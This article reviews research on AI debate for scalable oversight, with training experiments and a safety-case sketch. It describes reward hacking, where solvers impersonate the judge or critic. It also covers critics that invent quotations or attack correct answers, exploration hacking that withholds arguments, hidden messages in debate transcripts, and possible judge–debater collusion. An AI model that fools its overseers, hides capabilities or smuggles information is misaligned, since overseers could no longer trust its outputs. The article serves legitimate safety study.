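Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Consultants with similar training convinced the judge more often but didn't make it more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultants seemed to quote fewer and repeated themselves. The debaters that did well with this judge also did well with another judge, GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they may have learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained against.

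Rebuttals added little to judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77 per cent of the time after debates, and 75 per cent after reading arguments from two opposing consultants who never saw each other's. The gain from training seems to have come mostly from better use of evidence.

### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and others at Google DeepMind used a task with no hidden text. Alice solves a competition mathematics problem, Bob writes a short critique, and the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both Alice and Bob and learns from both roles. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which doesn't change during training and can solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The debating model starts slightly below that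 level but soon overtakes it.

The judge votes eight times on each debate. If Alice gets a share r of the votes, she earns r and Bob earns 1 − r, so six votes give her 0.75 and him 0.25. The team knows the correct answers but uses them only to measure the results. In a blog post with the same title, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Kenton follow the 2018 proposal in keeping only Alice's opening answer after training, so Bob's only role is to make her reward more accurate.

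To see whether the judge is getting worse, the DeepMind team uses the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 solutions are correct, and that during training the judge becomes much too generous:

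| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Judge's accuracy | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 630 | 70 | 60 | 240 | 87% | 0.69 |
| Late in training | 690 | 10 | 240 | 60 | 75% | 0.33 |

The judge still looks fairly accurate at the end because most solutions are correct, but the coefficient has fallen by half.

The team compared debate with two kinds of training that had no critic. In one, the judge read only Alice's solution. In the other, Alice earned a reward whenever her answer matched the known answer.

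| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the known answers. The two-point difference is less certain than the team's calculation suggests, because the team treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The team also pooled four debate runs and three baseline runs, and had only one run trained on the known answers.

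After accuracy peaked in the runs without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy and the judge's coefficient fell. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and Alice kept her accuracy. This is the more important difference because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so won't know when to stop training. Slower learning could explain part of the stability, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on Alice's solutions. But it wouldn't obviously explain why debate also reached a higher peak.

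### What Alice learned without a critic

Without a critic, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or a nonexistent critic. She did this in about 90 per cent of her solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete, and in almost all of them by 60 per cent. She also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

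These tricks also worked on new problems. The model earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones when the reward came from known answers, but this gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. The DeepMind team suggests this is because the judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems.

The team tried two other ways to protect the judge. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, because the judge often chose for reasons unrelated to correctness. When Alice had to write numbered steps of limited length, her accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.

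### Why Bob needed a word limit

In early runs, Bob's critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs. She learns from differences between the scores of her solutions, so she can't learn if Bob defeats correct and wrong solutions alike.

The team then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized Bob for going over, but did not limit his private reasoning. Training went similarly under all three limits, though with 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

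Brown-Cohen and Kenton think Bob, the critic, has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for every possible attack. They don't mind if he lies, since only Alice's solution needs to be correct, and they compare him to a highly motivated defense attorney. But his critiques didn't meet even that standard. They mixed some real objections with capital letters, bold type and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw.

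A word limit may stop an honest critic from pointing out an error that takes 300 words to explain, and Alice will then earn a reward for a wrong solution. The limit also addresses only the judge's preference for length. When Bob exploited that preference, he won nearly every debate, which a developer could see without an answer key. If he exploited another bias to win half of his debates, the win rate would look normal.

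Bob's instructions had little effect on any of this. Some runs told him to confirm correct solutions, but he rarely conceded by the end, because his reward depended on Alice losing. When the team told Alice to give wrong answers, the reward eventually overrode that instruction too, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as usual.

### A weaker judge and a reply from Alice

The DeepMind team then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its assessments to fewer than 50 words. With no critic, Alice fooled this judge very quickly. Adding Bob as a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting Alice reply to him slowed it further. Her accuracy then came close to what it had been in two-turn debates with the normal judge. Two-turn debates had already kept the normal judge stable, and adding the reply made no difference there.

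This is some evidence that an extra exchange can make up for a weaker judge. In two-turn debates before the weak judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. When Alice could reply, she answered in capital letters and made accusations of her own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after her reply.

When the team rewarded Bob for classifying solutions correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well, so he doesn't bluff simply because he can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. He learned much more slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were either too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

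### Critics that learned to attack everything

The DeepMind team contrasts its results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve competition problems and criticize solutions in front of a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack solutions whether or not they were correct, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. These results come from a single random seed.

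The solver improved while the judge got worse, which is possible if the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80 per cent of correct solutions and 40 per cent of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks reduce these rates to 30 and 5 per cent. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still six times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one. The solver can keep learning from these verdicts, although individual verdicts are unreliable.

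The DeepMind team attributes the different outcomes mainly to the problems the models were given. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and the judge could already assess the solutions well. The team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The DeepMind model still had to learn to solve its problems and to criticize solutions. It was also more capable, and the team trained all of its parameters.

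Incentives and speaking order can't explain why the judge held up better in DeepMind's two-turn debates than against the Qwen critic. Bob, in the DeepMind debates, and the Qwen critic both gained by persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, had no reward for honesty, and spoke last.

The word limit seems a better explanation. Bob also took over the debate when he could write without limit, even though DeepMind's problems were hard enough to leave room for learning. So this failure can happen without easy problems, though they may make it more likely.

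### Whether the critic has to be trained

If Bob's training causes so much trouble, a developer might prefer a critic that never changes. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by Dewi Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment, tested this idea without training a model. For each of 28 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge then estimated the probability that the solution in each pair was correct.

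To imitate training, suppose Alice draws n of her 50 solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and submits the one that scores highest. The solution ranked k-th from the bottom then has a probability of

(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ

of being the one she submits. With n = 1, every solution has a 2 per cent chance. With n = 10, the top one has an 18 per cent chance. Bob chooses his critiques in the same way, except that he wants the lowest score.

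Without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score lowered accuracy on programming problems but raised it by 20 percentage points on puzzles. With a critic, selection no longer lowered accuracy on programming problems. Selecting Bob's strongest critiques made no measurable difference on average. A reply from Alice improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs, where she did better with more time to think before answering.

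A follow-up comment on the work suggests that many critiques can still be useful because the judge's scores can be averaged. Averaging over ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging one added little, except on programming problems when Alice could reply.

In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, critics that didn't learn alongside Alice gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. The two findings may be compatible, because Arcadia Alignment could only select from what its models already wrote. Alice couldn't gradually discover a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, so Bob never had to learn to expose one. The Arcadia critics also wrote without reasoning first. They sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, which made the judge suspicious of the real one. Arcadia Alignment doesn't consider the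 question settled.

### What sets the pace of judge hacking

The DeepMind team says judge hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", where the policy is the model being trained. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (Wang, 2026) tested whether this gap in ability matters or only the quality of the judge. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics against judges of various sizes, without a critic. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the model being trained.

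Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The measure of hacking was

h = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀),

where f₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts before training and f is the share it accepts later. If a judge goes from accepting 20 per cent of wrong answers to 60 per cent, h is 0.5.

In two comparisons that Wang had chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if the gap determined how quickly judges are fooled. For example, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the 0.5-billion model than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over the 1.5-billion model, but it reached h = 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the larger judge. Judges with a higher AUC ended up less deeply fooled (a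 correlation of −0.69), although 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of quality from that of the gap.

Size was a poor guide to a judge's quality when the judges came from different developers. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with h at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. Even with good judges, training did not improve accuracy much. No pairing raised average accuracy by more than 4 points, while rewarding the larger model for correct answers raised it by 5.4.

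DeepMind's experiment with the weakened judge fits both explanations, since turning off the judge's reasoning made it worse and also put it further behind the model. Wang tested only one judge smaller than its model, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the model did. These experiments therefore barely test a judge far less able than the model, which is the case that matters most for scalable oversight.

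AUC may also miss the kind of weakness that Lyu and colleagues studied, such as a judge accepting a lone bracket as an answer. A test on ordinary answers won't reveal that weakness, though it can measure how well a judge catches ordinary mistakes. The models that Wang trained fooled their judges with mistakes of that kind, such as a wrong final sum in a fluent solution.

Zhou made a judge much harder to fool by having it commit to its own answer before assessing the model's. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9 to 1.2 per cent, and training against such a judge didn't bring the problem back. The judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has reached the same wrong answer itself, which was rare on grade-school problems. But it also rejects every correct answer it fails to reach itself. DeepMind's judge could solve only about two thirds of its problems, so under this rule it would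 have rejected many of Alice's correct solutions.

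## From correct verdicts to an honest system

If a model couldn't learn to fool the judge, developers could rely on the judge's rewards, but they would still need a reason to trust the trained model. It might have held something back during training, or it might behave differently once people start using it. Buhl and colleagues try to provide that reason with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

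### A research assistant in a sealed data center

The sketch concerns a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. One copy discusses research with the developers but can't run code. Another works in an offline data center. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data center. The sketch mostly covers the second copy. The first would need its own argument about dangers such as persuasion and blackmail.

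The developers train the system through debate, and a model that simulates a human judge gives the verdicts. They then have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game, so neither could gain much by debating differently.
2. Near that equilibrium, at most a small share of the system's answers are wrong.
3. The error rate stays below a limit ε while the system is in use.
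4. A system with error rate ε can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The conclusion depends on all four claims being true. If a developer were 80 per cent sure of each, and the doubts were independent, they should be only 41 per cent sure that all four are true. Buhl and colleagues therefore suggest combining the case with separate arguments, such as those based on tests that tempt the model to misbehave or on studies of its internal workings.

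### Reaching the equilibrium

Training can reach an equilibrium only if the judge rewards the same things consistently. The judge doesn't have to be right, since debaters can also reach an equilibrium with a judge that favors long answers.

Buhl and colleagues want a proof that debaters with realistic computing power can play the equilibrium. The published theorem for prover-estimator debate only partly provides this, because it covers only breakdowns into a few sub-claims and doesn't show how to construct Bob efficiently. Developers can see whether training has stopped improving the debaters, but it is much harder to show that training stopped at the equilibrium. The sketch cites a result that equilibria are easy to compute in leader-follower games small enough to write out as a table, but Buhl and colleagues consider this weak evidence.

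DeepMind's 2026 training runs are probably the closest existing test. They showed that a critic can help a judge stay reliable during training, but they did not show that the debaters had reached an equilibrium.

### Arguments that the model never tries

A capable model could also deliberately keep training from reaching the equilibrium. Suppose Bob knows a counterargument that would expose a certain kind of faked result, but never uses it because he doesn't want people to learn about it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Training can't reinforce a counterargument he never uses. If he used it in one debate in 1,000, it would come up about 100 times in 100,000 debates, and each win would make him more likely to use it again. Alice and Bob are the same model in the sketch, so one of them may well have a reason to protect the other.

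The judge can't do much about this, because it rules on the transcript and the missing argument isn't there. The sketch therefore requires "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. Nobody knows how to get them yet. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, Bob probably had no strong attacks left to discover, though he could hold back in this test too. Another is to draw many answers from a trusted model and see how much better the best ones score. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will also need new methods for looking inside the model.

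They still prefer this problem to detecting scheming directly, because a missed reward is easier to define than a hidden motive. But the guarantees are useful only with a good judge. If the judge is easy to fool, a model that explores thoroughly will find more ways to fool it.

### What the judge has to get right

Of the claims, the one about wrong answers depends most directly on the judge. Developers need debate because they can't check the system's answers against the truth. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare the debate with an imaginary procedure M, which lists every possible argument and counterargument and has the simulated judge evaluate the end of every branch. Developers would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers would still be mostly true if slightly disturbed.

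Obfuscated arguments could make debate's answers differ from M's, because M would find the hidden flaw and real debaters might not. Whether M's answers are true depends on the judge's systematic errors, since random ones should average out over training. Systematic errors can arise because people are wrong about the world or because the simulation mispredicts their answers. If people get at most 2 per cent of a set of questions wrong, and the simulation departs from their answers on at most 1 per cent, then the simulation gets at most 3 per cent wrong. That limit holds only for questions like those in the set, and debaters may steer the debate towards other kinds of question.

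Trial debates could provide evidence about the errors human judges make. In mathematics, for example, developers could compare people's verdicts with known answers, but the results may not carry over to research questions without known answers. The existing experiments with human judges used stories and claims about science and health, not AI research. Buhl and colleagues leave open how much systematic error is too much.

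The simulated judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. One proposed safeguard is to test whether the judge model is capable of such deception. However, a model too weak to deceive in this way may also be unable to tell when the debaters are misleading it.

M itself could be wrong even with a perfect judge. Alice might use a word in different senses in different branches, as in the iceberg debate, and a judge who sees only the ends of branches wouldn't notice. Cross-examination catches this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. Some true answers may also have no good step-by-step defense. Buhl and colleagues think this is especially likely in AI research, where choosing a good project often depends on taste.

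### Keeping the system honest in use

AISI's *Learning Theory*, a page of the institute's research agenda, points out that a model that did well in training can still act unsafely in a different setting. It might behave well only while it expects developers to correct it. The 2018 proposal let users drop the debate after training, but in the sketch training never stops. The system debates every answer it gives and every action it takes in the data center, with questions such as whether this was the right next step. Developers update the model after every k decisions.

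The judge must therefore be cheap enough to rule on everything the system does, so in practice it has to be a model. It must also stay reliable as the questions change. The evidence here would mostly concern engineering, such as whether updates are frequent enough.

Buhl and colleagues suggest a formula for the damage. Let L be the most that one decision can cost, T the number of decisions and ε′ the error rate at the equilibrium. Ignoring constant factors, the system does worse than a fully aligned one by at most

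L × k × √T + L × ε′ × T.

The term with √T is the loss from the model drifting between updates, and the term with ε′ is the loss from wrong verdicts. If k is 100 and ε′ is 1 per cent, drift could cause a loss of 100,000 L over a million decisions, and wrong verdicts a loss of 10,000 L. Both terms reach a million L after 100 million decisions, and after that the term for wrong verdicts is larger. Further training against the same judge doesn't remove the wrong verdicts.

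### How many mistakes the setting can bear

Because nobody knows where the judge fails, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as the setting allows. They ask how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a piece of research. The table shows the chance that the system makes enough errors to cause unacceptable harm, assuming it takes 1,000 actions in one run and its errors are independent.

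| Error rate | One bad action is enough | Ten are needed | Thirty are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.99% | 54% | 1 in 5 million |
| 0.1% | 63% | 1 in 9 million | almost 0 |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With an error rate of 1 per cent, the system takes about ten bad actions per run, which is tolerable if sabotage requires thirty. If a single bad action can cause a catastrophe, even an error rate of 0.01 per cent leaves almost a one in ten chance of catastrophe in every run. Reducing that chance to one in a million would require an error rate of one in a billion. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low, a developer would have to check about three billion randomly chosen actions and find no errors.

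The good entries in the table depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Over 1,000 runs, an error rate of 1 per cent allows 10,000 bad actions. If these came in groups of thirty, they could ruin 333 runs without raising the average error rate. So the judge's mistakes must be both rare and spread out. They might cluster if the judge misunderstands one statistical method and some projects use it throughout. Resetting the data center makes it harder for the system to coordinate across runs, but does nothing to prevent clusters within a run. Even across runs, Buhl and colleagues note that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating.

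As an extra check, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every debate. If each debate had an independent 20 per cent chance of missing a flaw, ten debates would all miss it in about one in 10 million flawed papers. But if the judge has the same blind spot in each debate, ten are no better than one. The rule also rejects some sound papers. If a sound paper has an independent 2 per cent chance of failing each debate by mistake, it has an 18 per cent chance of failing at least one of ten.

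The evidence for this last claim would come mainly from experts thinking through possible attacks. Buhl and colleagues don't extend it to high-stakes settings, where retraining after a mistake comes too late. They hope developers could instead debate possible actions before the system takes one, and that people make fewer mistakes where the damage would be greatest, but they are "far from confident" that this would work. They also conclude that the argument as a whole isn't strong with current techniques.

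*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises another objection, which applies to safety cases of this kind in general. It compares them with practice in safety-critical industries and finds that they mostly justify a system after it is built, with too little thought about reducing hazards throughout its life. This seems only partly fair to the debate sketch, which includes training during deployment as part of the design. Its authors also used the sketch to choose research problems before any such system existed.

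### True statements with a second purpose

In the sketch, "honesty" just means giving correct answers. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a paper could contain true but subtly misleading statements that the debates don't catch.

A debater can also mislead the judge while arguing for a correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is, using only true evidence, but choose evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a view about who is to blame, which nobody had asked the debaters to discuss. When several arguments would win, the debater can choose among them for reasons of its own.

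Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for doubly-efficient debate. The rules have to allow small inaccuracies because honest estimates vary slightly. A debater can use that allowance to convey information unrelated to the verdict, with almost no effect on its chance of winning. Each statement reveals very little, but the information accumulates over a long debate. This debater isn't perfectly honest, only accurate enough to stay within the rules, so the bridge example is closer to the claim in the title. The work is theoretical and includes no tests on language models. It also measures what an ideal reader could learn from a transcript, whether or not a real judge would notice it.

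As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a pattern of small deviations over many rounds, even if each deviation is acceptable alone. This limits what the debater can get away with, but it gives the judge more work and addresses only the strategy they studied.

The problem may be worse when developers keep transcripts for auditors or later judges, since each new reader receives the same hidden message. It also matters for the safety case, which relies on the data center having few routes to the outside world, because a debate transcript that people read would be another route. Holland and colleagues suggest restricting access, shortening debates or making the reported figures less precise, and say that each option's effect on correctness needs its own study.

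### Yudkowsky and Irving

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both the 2018 proposal and the safety case, is more hopeful about problems like these than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI. The two debated for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, they began by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people, to be too hard for today's institutions or any that closely resemble them. Irving strongly disagreed. They then discussed the plans of Resolution, Irving's new research organization, followed by scalable oversight in depth.

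Despite his disagreement, Irving doesn't think AI companies have solved the problem. In an interview with Tom Reed of the podcast 80,000 Hours, he described their strategy as training a model's character, adding some form of scalable oversight and doing a lot of monitoring. He thinks this might work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. Until models pass human ability, people can usually tell whether their work is good and correct it, but after that he expects models to increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors.

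The safety case can't settle the dispute, because it assumes that the system isn't extremely superhuman. Buhl and colleagues hope that such a system could do essential alignment research before stronger ones arrive. Yudkowsky's doubt about institutions applies even to this modest plan, because the company would have to keep retraining on schedule and isolate every run, including when a deadline made that inconvenient. No theorem about debate can guarantee that the company will follow the protocol. Buhl and colleagues propose regular outside checks that it does.
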